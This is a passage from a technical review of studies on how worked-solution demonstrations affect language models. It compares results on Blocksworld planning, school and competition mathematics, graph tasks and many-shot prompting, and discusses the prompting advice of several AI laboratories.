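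| Random search, positions restated | 82 | 73 | 82 | 77 |

Sel and colleagues report human accuracy of 78%, so GPT-4 and Claude did slightly better than people. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, never got above 6%.

Restating the positions mattered more than search for three of these four models, although the paper gives search more attention. For GPT-4, search added 10 points and restating the positions another 39. Without the restatements, the model has to work out the current arrangement from all the moves so far. Sel and colleagues saw it make moves that fitted some other arrangement. They checked this on Logistics, a task about delivering packages by truck and plane, by comparing the positions Llama 3.1 70B assumed with those its moves would have produced. They found far fewer mismatches when the demonstrations restated the positions.

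This also helps explain the earlier results. Five of the six demonstrations in the prompt by Sel and colleagues put all the blocks on the table and then build, which is the general algorithm that Stechly and colleagues used. The prompt by Sel and colleagues includes both a method and the arrangement of the blocks at every move. Stechly and colleagues' progression proof restated the arrangement at every move but contained no method, and their general algorithm had a method but seldom listed all the positions.

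The comparison with ordinary demonstrations is not entirely fair. GPT-4's responses to the ordinary prompt averaged 67 tokens, which leaves little room for anything except the plan, while its responses to the full prompt averaged 313. If the shorter responses contained almost no reasoning, the ordinary prompt was closer to an answer-only prompt, and part of the gain came simply from writing out steps.

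The reply also leaves the original question open. Sel and colleagues followed the set-up of PlanBench, the standard planning benchmark for language models, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. Demonstrations with four blocks made GPT-4 fairly reliable on problems of about that size, but they didn't test whether the method carries over to twenty blocks.

### Reasoning models

These GPT-4 results are all out of date, because reasoning models hardly need demonstrations for problems of this size. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 587 of 600 PlanBench problems, according to *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026).

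Harder tests have replaced PlanBench. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 45 newly generated Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 3, GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 29 with a limit of half an hour per problem. The prompt contained two answer-only demonstrations, both from other kinds of planning problem, so it didn't show how to solve Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless often used the general algorithm, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal from there.

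The model may have succeeded because it had seen a lot of Blocksworld in training. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 31 of the 45 problems, while GPT-5 dropped from 21 to 12. But Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognized Blocksworld anyway, so the test doesn't fully rule out familiarity.

More reasoning helps small models with some parts of planning more than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought demonstrations, combined with built-in reasoning mode, made the models better at judging whether a move is allowed and what it changes, but they remained poor at working out which situations can be reached. Reachability is the same kind of question as whether a path joins two nodes, though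 a planning problem usually has far more possible situations than a benchmark graph has nodes.

Even the strongest models do worse as problems get harder. *PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about systems whose state changes step by step. In one set of results, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.5% to 82.5% to 69.0% across what appear to be three levels of difficulty, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 94.0% to 74.0% to 54.5%.

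Bohnet and colleagues looked for the problem size at which Gemini 3 Pro starts to fail. Their prompt contained the rules and one answer-only demonstration with four blocks. In one set of problems, the model had to dig out a single block from one of twelve towers of similar height. It solved every listed problem with towers of up to about 150 blocks, or about 1,800 blocks in total. It first failed at a height of about 170, where the shortest plan has 301 moves. The tallest towers it solved had about 310 blocks and required 619 moves. All its valid plans were as short as possible. In successful attempts across all the sets of problems, it consistently used about 47 reasoning tokens per move, which suggests it was working through the moves one by one.

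The change seems less abrupt than the sudden switch from perfect plans to complete failure that Bohnet and colleagues describe. Of the 20 failed plans they list for the tower problems, 10 had exactly as many moves as the shortest solution, and 3 had two fewer. A failed plan of the right length probably follows the right procedure but names a wrong block somewhere.

The failures don't fit a constant error rate, however. Gemini 3 Pro solved five of the eight problems that needed plans of 301 to 619 moves, which corresponds to roughly one mistake per thousand moves. At that rate it should have solved about half of the next few problems, which needed 665 to 705 moves, but it solved none of them and none of the longer ones.

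## Stronger models on mathematics: demonstrations ignored or copied

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of its Blocksworld problems without seeing a single Blocksworld demonstration, so newer models may no longer need worked solutions. Two studies from 2025 tested this on mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that demonstrations made almost no difference to recent models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, found that demonstrations lowered the accuracy of reasoning models, and that adding more lowered it further. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built NLGraph.)

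### A script that took the last number

Cheng and colleagues tested models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 5,000 harder high-school competition problems from MATH. Most of the models came from the open Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, which lack the long built-in reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the prompt without demonstrations was zero-shot chain of thought.

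Popular testing toolkits such as OpenCompass graded GSM8K by taking the last number in the response. On one problem about walking speed, a model correctly gave 6 as its boxed answer, but the script recorded 12 and marked it wrong. The 12 must have come from a remark after the answer.

Demonstrations hid this fault because each one ended with "So the answer is" and a boxed number, and a model that copied this ending would stop there. With the old script, prompts with demonstrations scored higher than the zero-shot prompt. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box, the zero-shot prompt scored higher. This first comparison was unfair to demonstrations, because only the zero-shot scores were corrected. Their later experiments on the number and choice of demonstrations used the new script throughout.

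They also blanked out parts of the demonstrations and graded the answers with the old script. Replacing the questions with "xxx" lowered accuracy, and replacing the working as well lowered it further. The demonstrations still helped as long as they kept the phrase "So the answer is". Without that phrase, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level, so much of the apparent benefit had come from showing the model how to end its response.

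Some of the gains on graph problems may have the same cause, since GraphOmni's script also depended on how a model phrased its answer.

### Two to eight demonstrations

Using the corrected script, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, including random choice, similarity to the question and the number of steps in the solution. In most cases, the recent models did no better with the demonstrations than with the zero-shot prompt, and sometimes they did worse.

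Cheng and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from two to eight for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt usually scored highest. Four or six demonstrations with long solutions beat it in a couple of cases, but only by about 0.2 percentage points, or two to three problems. On MATH, nearly every set of demonstrations did worse than none. They plot the accuracy for each number but don't mention a steady decline from two to eight in their discussion. The results they describe suggest that demonstrations can slightly lower accuracy, but not that each additional one lowers it further.

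Their appendix makes it possible to judge how large a difference has to be. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong with the zero-shot prompt and 182 wrong with eight demonstrations, but only 91 of these were the same problems. The demonstrations therefore changed the result on 92 + 91 = 183 problems, or 13.9% of the total. Using the formula for two prompts tested on the same problems, the standard error of the difference is

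√(0.139 / 1,319) ≈ 0.010,

or one percentage point. A difference would have to be about two points to be statistically significant, ten times the gain from the best demonstrations.

The overlap also shows that many individual results can change while the totals stay similar. Adding eight demonstrations altered the result on about one problem in seven. Any change to the prompt would alter some results, since a different word early in a solution can lead to a different calculation later. The changes show that the demonstrations affected the model's output, but not that the model learned anything from them.

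Demonstrations did help older and weaker models, with Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B all improving significantly. The corrected script accepted their answers with or without the copied ending, so these gains probably came from better reasoning. However, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without demonstrations. Qwen2.5 1.5B is less than a quarter of the size of Llama 2 7B, so size alone doesn't determine which models benefit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that a few more add nothing.

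In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought demonstrations made their smallest models worse. Together, the results suggest that a very weak model can't follow a worked solution, a somewhat better one gains from it, and a strong one can already use the method without it. Which group a model belongs to probably depends on the subject, since school mathematics is common in training data and full traces of breadth-first search are presumably much rarer. Qwen2.5 7B needed no demonstrations for mathematics, but it was among the open models that, as a group, gained from them in GraphOmni. Part of that gain may have come from formatting.

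### Scrambled solutions

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the Qwen2.5 models used the content of the demonstrations by damaging the worked solutions. They replaced a random half of the words with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word with "XXX". In the printed samples, the demonstration's question stays intact.

One of these solutions works out how long Kalinda and her mother need to finish a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places four pieces a minute and her mother places two, so together they need 360 / 6 = 60 minutes. The shuffled version begins "they Kalinda is 6 pieces a read they" and continues like this for hundreds of words, so nobody could learn a method from it.

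Damaging the demonstrations made little difference in most cases. Qwen2.5 72B did as well with half the words in the solutions replaced as with the solutions intact, and sometimes slightly better. This is good evidence that the larger model wasn't relying on the demonstrations to learn how to solve the problems.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, which goes a little too far. They also tried demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model than the ones they were testing. Accuracy was generally higher with these than with the eight traditional demonstrations, and with six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions, Qwen2.5 72B slightly exceeded its zero-shot score on MATH. If the models had ignored the demonstrations completely, accuracy wouldn't have depended on who wrote them, although the better ones may have only done less harm.

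The other evidence is a plot of attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the calculation. For one GSM8K problem, a single attention component in the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B gave the demonstrations little weight. Averages over all components in each layer looked similar. But an average can hide a few components that copy from the demonstrations, and information from early in the prompt can reach the last layer through the tokens in between. The scrambling test is more convincing because it measures the effect on answers.

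### DeepSeek-R1's solutions as demonstrations

Wang and colleagues gave reasoning models much longer solutions. They tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and two models, with 7 and 32 billion, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, so these two had already learned from R1's solutions.

The demonstrations were also R1 solutions, taken from a collection of 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. For each test question, a program found the problems closest in meaning. The test questions came from AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

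| Change in accuracy compared with no demonstrations | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | down about 6 to 16 points | down 1 to 5 points |
| Three demonstrations | down by up to 35 points | down 4 to 8 points |

Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests, and it fell further as Wang and colleagues added demonstrations. This is clearer evidence that additional worked solutions can lower accuracy than any of the graph experiments in the earlier sections provides.

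AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. One demonstration cost the models about two to five problems, and the largest loss with three demonstrations was ten or eleven. A loss of two problems by one model could easily be chance, but a loss of ten is much too large for that. The consistency of the results matters as well. If one demonstration had no effect, each of the ten comparisons would be about as likely to show a gain as a loss, and the chance of ten losses would be roughly one in a thousand. (The true chance is somewhat higher, because the models answered the same questions and their results are not independent.)

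The large drop with three demonstrations may be partly due to lack of space. Wang and colleagues limited the combined prompt and response to about 32,000 tokens. An R1 solution used for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens of reasoning and 751 tokens of final answer. Three solutions of average length would take up about 20,700 tokens, leaving roughly 12,000 for the new problem and the model's own reasoning. The longest solutions had more than 13,000 tokens of reasoning, so some prompts may have left almost no room. If a model ran out of space before finishing, its answer would count as wrong even if the demonstrations hadn't misled it.

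This can't easily explain the loss after one demonstration, which would normally leave about 25,000 tokens, but it could help explain why accuracy fell less on GPQA, where three demonstrations used only about 9,700 tokens. GPQA also has four options per question, so a confused model can still get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a correct guess is very unlikely.

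### A copied step and a missed lesson

Wang and colleagues identify two ways demonstrations mislead a model. The model can mistake a similar problem for the same one and copy steps that don't apply, or it can fail to pick out the useful strategy and adapt it.

Wang and colleagues' main case of copying is an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The demonstration also used the digits 1 to 8, but the task was to form two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. On the new problem, the model concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add to 18. They treat this as a misapplied step.

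The step is correct. A number is divisible by 11 if the difference between the two sums is a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add to 36, so the difference must also be even, which leaves only 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but the four smallest digits already add to 10. Both sums must therefore be 18.

The model left out the other condition. A number divisible by 22 must also be even, so its last digit has to be 2, 4, 6 or 8. Of the 4,608 arrangements with equal sums, only half, 2,304, end in an even digit. The demonstration may have led the model to omit that condition, but the step it seems to have copied wasn't the mistake.

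The other AIME case concerns eight people choosing from sixteen chairs in a row so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. Chairs 1 and 2 can both be taken, but not 1, 2 and 3. The demonstration had a stricter rule, that no two neighbouring items could be chosen, and its solution listed the forbidden pairs, such as A–B and B–C. The model should have reused the method of listing forbidden patterns, which in the new problem are groups of three. Instead, it applied the demonstration's stricter rule to the chairs. That rule allows only 9 sets of chairs, whereas the correct number is 2,907.

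Wang and colleagues present this as a strategy that failed to transfer, but it also illustrates copying better than the problem about digits does. The model used a rule from the demonstration even though it contradicted the new question. The equivalent mistake on a graph problem would be to use an edge from the demonstration's graph, which would make the answer a hallucination.

A physics problem in the appendix shows a missed strategy more clearly. The demonstration was a calculation of how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. It had three steps: finding the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthening it to account for time dilation, and multiplying the result by the particle's speed. The new problem needed the same steps, but the model left out time dilation and got a distance that was too short.

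These cases show what can go wrong, but Wang and colleagues don't count how often each kind of failure occurs. A model could also misread the rule about chairs without seeing any demonstration. Comparing its responses to the same questions with and without demonstrations would show which mistakes appear only with them.

### Extracting the lesson and withholding the solution

Wang and colleagues first let the model reason with one demonstration in the prompt, then removed the demonstration before the model wrote its final answer. Accuracy improved but was still lower than with no demonstrations. Since the final answer no longer depended directly on the demonstration, the remaining loss must have come from the reasoning, which the demonstration had already influenced.

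The full method, Insight-to-Solve, also keeps the worked solution out of the reasoning. The model first compares the demonstration's question with the new one, without trying to solve either. It then reads the worked solution and lists strategies that could carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem using only the comparison and the list. In the chairs example, a useful strategy would be "list the forbidden patterns", without the list of forbidden pairs. In an extended version, the model then suggests, checks and applies corrections to its reasoning for up to three rounds.

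Both versions use more computation than answering once, so Wang and colleagues compared the basic version with majority voting (self-consistency) over 3 answers and the extended version with majority voting over 32.

| Accuracy, % | Answering once | Majority of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Majority of 32 | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
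| AIME, R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 7B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 14B | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| GPQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

Insight-to-Solve never did worse than answering once without a demonstration. Showing the models a full solution had lowered their AIME scores by at least 6 points, so withholding it seems to prevent that drop.

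It's less clear that the extracted lessons helped. Compared with majority voting over three answers, the basic version of Insight-to-Solve gained less than one problem on AIME and less than half a question on GPQA. The extended version was slightly worse than majority voting over 32 answers on AIME, but better for two of the three models on GPQA. Majority voting doesn't need demonstrations, so much of the improvement could have come from the extra computation. Running Insight-to-Solve with lessons from unrelated problems would have shown how much the demonstrations themselves contributed.

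GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, gained the most. Its AIME score rose from 34.0% to 48.0%, or about four problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points. For the distilled 7B model, the paper's introduction reports gains of 12.0 points on AIME and 4.8 on GPQA from the extended version, but the results table supports only 9.3 and 3.9.

### Why only one study found large losses

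One study found that demonstrations had almost no effect, while the other found large losses in accuracy, which would not occur if models ignored the demonstrations. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

The most obvious difference is that Cheng and colleagues tested ordinary chat models, while Wang and colleagues tested reasoning models. Part of the comparison is closer because both teams used R1 solutions as demonstrations. Up to four of these did not seriously lower the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K and MATH, but a single one lowered the accuracy of R1-distilled 7B, which DeepSeek built on a Qwen2.5 model, on AIME. Reasoning training may make a model more likely to imitate a long solution it has just read, but the comparison can't establish this because the test problems also differed.

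Problem difficulty could also explain much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues found that demonstrations were harmless on GSM8K and slightly harmful on MATH, and AIME is harder than either. A distracted model can still solve a two-step arithmetic problem, but it will get an AIME problem wrong if it overlooks one condition.

The demonstrations also differed in length, because R1 writes less on easy problems. Its solution to Kalinda's puzzle is a few hundred words, while the solutions used for AIME averaged more than 6,000 tokens. Similarity to the question seems less likely to explain the drop by itself, because Cheng and colleagues also chose demonstrations by similarity in some tests and saw no comparable drop. However, a loose match among school problems may be less misleading than two problems about the digits 1 to 8.

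Neither team tested both kinds of model on the same questions with the same demonstrations, so their results don't separate these causes. The results are compatible, though, because Cheng and colleagues showed only that several models didn't need the content of short solutions to fairly easy problems. Reasoning models may not ignore thousands of tokens about a problem that looks like the one they have to solve.

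### What the laboratories advise

DeepSeek had raised the problem in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the model. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek warned that reasoning models are sensitive to prompts and that the demonstrations in standard benchmarks might lower their scores, so it tested R1 without demonstrations. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) turned this into general advice to avoid demonstrations with R1.

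That advice is too broad, since reasoning models gain from many demonstrations on some tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.77% with no demonstrations to 91.29% with thirty. The line between a four-star and a five-star review is partly a convention, which a model can pick up from demonstrations but not from the review itself. A well-posed graph or mathematics problem includes all the information needed to solve it.

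OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without demonstrations first. If the output has to meet complex requirements, users can add a few that closely match the instructions. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's advice to avoid "chain-of-thought prompts" as support for their finding, but that advice concerns instructions such as "think step by step", not worked solutions. OpenAI considers such instructions unnecessary for models that already reason internally. A later general guide, *Prompt engineering*, presents demonstrations as a way to steer a model towards a new task. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, gives no advice on whether to include demonstrations.

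Google is more favourable to demonstrations. *Prompt design strategies*, which covers Gemini 3, recommends always including some, mainly to show the response format, and warns that a model may imitate them too closely if there are too many. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* also recommends several for Gemini models that reason before answering. Its sample prompt uses demonstrations that give only the answer, about the tallest mountain and the largest ocean, so it offers no guidance on problems that take many steps.

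Anthropic used to recommend three to five demonstrations and told users that "More examples = better performance". The demonstrations section of its *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, no longer includes that claim. Anthropic still calls demonstrations one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and recommends varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Of these companies, only Anthropic has a guide that specifically covers worked solutions for reasoning models. It advises presenting each one as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, because the demonstration will influence how Claude reasons about similar problems. This format is closer to Insight-to-Solve's short list of strategies than to a 6,000-token transcript. For reasoning in general, Anthropic finds that a broad instruction to think thoroughly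 often works better than a detailed plan written by a person.

Anthropic is more sceptical about demonstrations of how to use software tools. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar writes that these demonstrations limit the range of approaches the newest models explore, and recommends designing clearer tools instead. Anthropic removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding product for these models and measured no loss on its coding tests. But the cuts also included rules and repeated instructions, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing the demonstrations alone.

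## Larger numbers of demonstrations: up to 32 on graphs and 128 on mathematics

On AIME and GPQA, reasoning models lost accuracy after only one to three demonstrations, but accuracy has often risen in experiments with many more. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 demonstrations of a graph task, and accuracy rose in every model they tested. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 worked solutions in a prompt. Adding solutions had erratic effects on ordinary chat models but usually improved reasoning models.

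### Fruit on a hidden grid

In the graph task, each node is a fruit on a grid, with edges to the fruits beside, above and below it. The prompt doesn't show the grid. It gives a random walk (a list of 48 to 80 fruits, each a neighbour of the one before) and then several solved pairs. In each pair, the second fruit is two steps to the right of the first. The model must name the fruit two steps to the right of a new one.

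One printed walk begins "plum, tomato, plum, prune". The pairs include lemon with cherry and berry with banana, and the question is what goes with pear. The walk and the pairs together fit this grid:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |
| lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| prune | plum | tomato | (not in the walk) |

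The answer is cucumber. The walk never goes directly between pear and berry, so a model has to infer that edge from the rest of the grid. On NLGraph or GraphArena, using an edge that the prompt doesn't list would be a hallucination. Success on this task therefore doesn't show that demonstrations stop models from inventing edges.

Each demonstration is a complete problem of the same kind, with its own walk, pairs and answer, but with the fruits in different places. It gives the answer without any reasoning. Matsutani and colleagues tested six open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on five types of grid with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. Accuracy rose and then levelled off. For these models, the researchers counted the fruit on the grid with the highest probability as the model's answer, so better formatting can't explain the gains.

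They also tested GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus with reasoning off or set to low, and told them to reply with a single fruit. These models also improved substantially, and GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80% with 32 demonstrations.

Much of the improvement came from a shortcut. On a four-by-four grid, only eight fruits have another fruit two steps to their right, which makes eight pairs with no fruit in common. The prompt contains six of these pairs and one fruit from a seventh. A model can learn from the demonstrations that no fruit appears twice, without working out anything about the grid, and rule out these thirteen fruits. Guessing among the remaining three gives 33% accuracy, compared with 6% for guessing among all sixteen.

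To measure the effect, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which removes the information about edges but keeps the pairs. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their gain probably came from elimination. The three closed models did clearly worse. Also, when they answered with one of the three remaining fruits, they were right more than a third of the time, and this rate rose with more demonstrations. The stronger models were therefore using the graph as well as the shortcut.

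The demonstrations did not make the grid easier to recover from a network's internal activity. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from this activity whether two fruits are neighbours. Near the middle of Qwen3 4B, the probe ranked a neighbouring pair above a non-neighbouring pair about 78% of the time with no demonstrations and 76% with sixteen. The researchers also erased the information the probe had found and measured how much more this damaged the answers than erasing an equal amount of unrelated activity. The extra damage was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations, and the increase was statistically significant in 12 of 15 comparisons. This suggests that the models already represented part of the grid without demonstrations and used it more with them.

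### Up to 128 worked solutions

Chung and colleagues used the solutions that come with each dataset as chain-of-thought demonstrations. They tested on GSM8K, several subjects from MATH, and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels. For comparison, they included simple classification tasks such as BANKING77, where the model assigns a bank customer's message to one of 77 categories.

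As the number of demonstrations grew, the chat models improved steadily on the sorting tasks, but on the reasoning tasks they were unstable and often got worse. Llama 3.3 70B also lost accuracy on mathematics, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

It's hard to tell how large these losses were. For the smaller chat models, the main charts show each score as a distance from that model's average, divided by its usual variation, so a one-point drop can look as large as a much bigger one. An appendix gives percentages for geometry, averaged over five orders of the demonstrations, and the losses there look smaller. Qwen2.5 14B went from 58.4% with 16 demonstrations to 57.4% with 90, which could be chance. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%.

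Chung and colleagues report consistent gains for the reasoning models QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1, and nearly consistent gains for two Qwen3 models. The table gives scores for the larger Qwen3 model and GPT-5.2.

| Accuracy by number of demonstrations, % | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
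| Qwen3 14B, DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3 14B's entire gain on geometry came between 64 and 128 demonstrations. The percentages fit a test of 479 problems, so it got 33 more right with 128 demonstrations than with 16. If a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong, a difference of about 4 points would be statistically significant, and this one is 6.9 points. On number theory, with a new set of demonstrations, the average over five orders rose at every step, from 86.3% to 91.2%. This is better evidence of steady improvement than any single row in the table. GPT-5.2 gained nothing on geometry. Qwen3 14B's decline on DetectiveQA amounts to five questions out of 154, too few to mean much.

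These tables start at 16 demonstrations. They show that 128 worked solutions can be better than 16, but without zero-shot scores they don't show whether 128 are better than none.

The geometry scores are also suspiciously low. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model than GPT-5.2, scored 86.3% on a mixed sample of MATH problems. Chung and colleagues' script required the final answer to match the reference exactly, so it may have rejected correct answers written in a different notation. If it did, some of the gain from extra demonstrations could have come from the model learning the notation used in MATH answers.

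### Whether the models used the steps

Chung and colleagues tested whether the written steps mattered by replacing the steps in every demonstration with those from the first. Each demonstration kept its own question and final answer.

| Accuracy on geometry, % | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, correct solutions | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, one solution repeated | 57.6 | 65.8 |
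| Qwen3 14B, correct solutions | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, one solution repeated | 67.0 | 70.6 |

They conclude that with 128 demonstrations the models absorbed the procedures, but the table gives more support to the view that the gains came from elsewhere in the demonstrations. With the wrong working in all but one demonstration, Qwen3 8B still gained 8.1 of its 9.4 points, and Qwen3 14B made about half of its gain. The differences between correct and wrong working are only 1.3 and 2.5 points, or 6 and 12 problems. Neither is significant, because even if just a tenth of the answers had switched between right and wrong, a difference would have to reach 2.8 points. Most of the smaller model's gain must have come from the questions and answers, which fits the idea that it was learning the notation.

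In another test, Chung and colleagues kept all 128 demonstrations but switched off the reasoning that Qwen3 models write before answering. On geometry, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.8% for the 14B model and from 67.0% to 62.6% for the 8B. Both also lost 3 to 5 points on number theory. The researchers infer that models need to reason to benefit from so many worked solutions, but reasoning helps with mathematics whatever the prompt contains. If their inference were right, switching off reasoning should lower accuracy more with 128 demonstrations than with 16, and they report the comparison only for 128.

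On geometry, Qwen3 14B's reasoning was 24% shorter with 128 demonstrations than with 16, and its accuracy was higher. The model may have needed less trial and error, or imitated the short MATH solutions.

It also mattered who had written the solutions. The next table gives Qwen3 8B's accuracy on number theory, averaged over five orders.

| Author of the solutions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
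| The dataset | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 8B itself | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| A stronger model | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |

With solutions from the stronger model, accuracy fell by 8.4 points, or around 45 problems, between 32 and 128 demonstrations. This drop is far larger than the variation between orders. Extra worked solutions can therefore lower a reasoning model's accuracy, even in the study that found reasoning models gaining from them. The other two rows also peak at 64.

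Chung and colleagues argue that demonstrations work best when the model finds them easy to understand, and that its own solutions are the easiest. This fits the results for 64 and 128 demonstrations, but with 16 or 32 the stronger model's solutions worked better. Correctness seems to have mattered less. On geometry, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 36% with demonstrations it had written itself, all ending in wrong answers, but never averaged more than 33% with the dataset's correct solutions.

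### Similar problems as demonstrations

People often choose demonstrations that resemble the question. To test this practice, Chung and colleagues measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that a program can compare. For each test question, they built one set from the most similar training problems and one from the least similar. They also used an original set not selected by similarity. The results are averages over five models, two of them reasoning models.

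On BANKING77, the most similar demonstrations worked best. Two messages about a lost card probably belong in the same category, so a model can often copy the label. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the most similar demonstrations consistently did worse than either of the other sets. This was true for both reasoning models and chat models.

One of their examples shows how a close match can mislead. The question gives a right-angled triangle XYZ with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at W, also at a right angle, and the task is to find the distance from W to Z. The longest side is 100, so by similar triangles the answer is 80² / 100 = 64. The retrieved problem also begins with "In the diagram", describes right-angled triangles and includes drawing code. But its triangles have angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and its solution repeatedly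 halves the longest side, which does not work for a triangle with sides of 60, 80 and 100.

The similarity here is in wording, but a solver needs a problem with the same method. On a benchmark where every question asks for a shortest path, all the demonstrations share the method, so this mismatch shouldn't arise. A demonstration whose graph has almost the same nodes as the question's could still make it easier to copy an edge from the wrong graph. Chung and colleagues did not test graph problems.

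### The order of the demonstrations

The order of the demonstrations can affect accuracy. Chung and colleagues tried five random orders and found that accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more between orders as the number of demonstrations grew, while the variation on sorting tasks stayed small.

They repeated the test with new demonstrations, and the results only partly support this. For Qwen2.5 14B on geometry, the standard deviation between orders rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90. For Qwen3 14B on number theory, it was 0.9 with 16 and 0.8 with 128. Estimates from five orders are imprecise, so neither result is strong evidence about a trend.

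The size of the variation matters more for the graph experiments. Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 8.1 points with 32 geometry demonstrations, so two random orders of the same solutions could easily differ by ten points. A researcher who added a third or fourth demonstration and tested only one order could mistake a change caused by the order for one caused by the extra demonstration.

Chung and colleagues also developed a way of choosing the order, called Curvilinear Demonstration Selection. The embedding model gives each demonstration a position in a space where similar texts are close together, and an order of demonstrations then becomes a path through that space. If **u** is the step that leads to a demonstration and **v** is the step that leaves it, the path turns there by the angle

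θ = arccos( **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|) ).

The method looks for a path with short steps and small turns, so that the subject changes gradually. Trying every order of 128 demonstrations is impossible, so a program treats the search as a travelling salesman problem and finds a good route, though not necessarily the best one, in less than a minute.

To check that smoothness itself mattered, the researchers also made an ordering with short steps but sharp turns. They used a second embedding model for that comparison.

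| GPT-5.2, geometry, % | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Smooth order | 81.2 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
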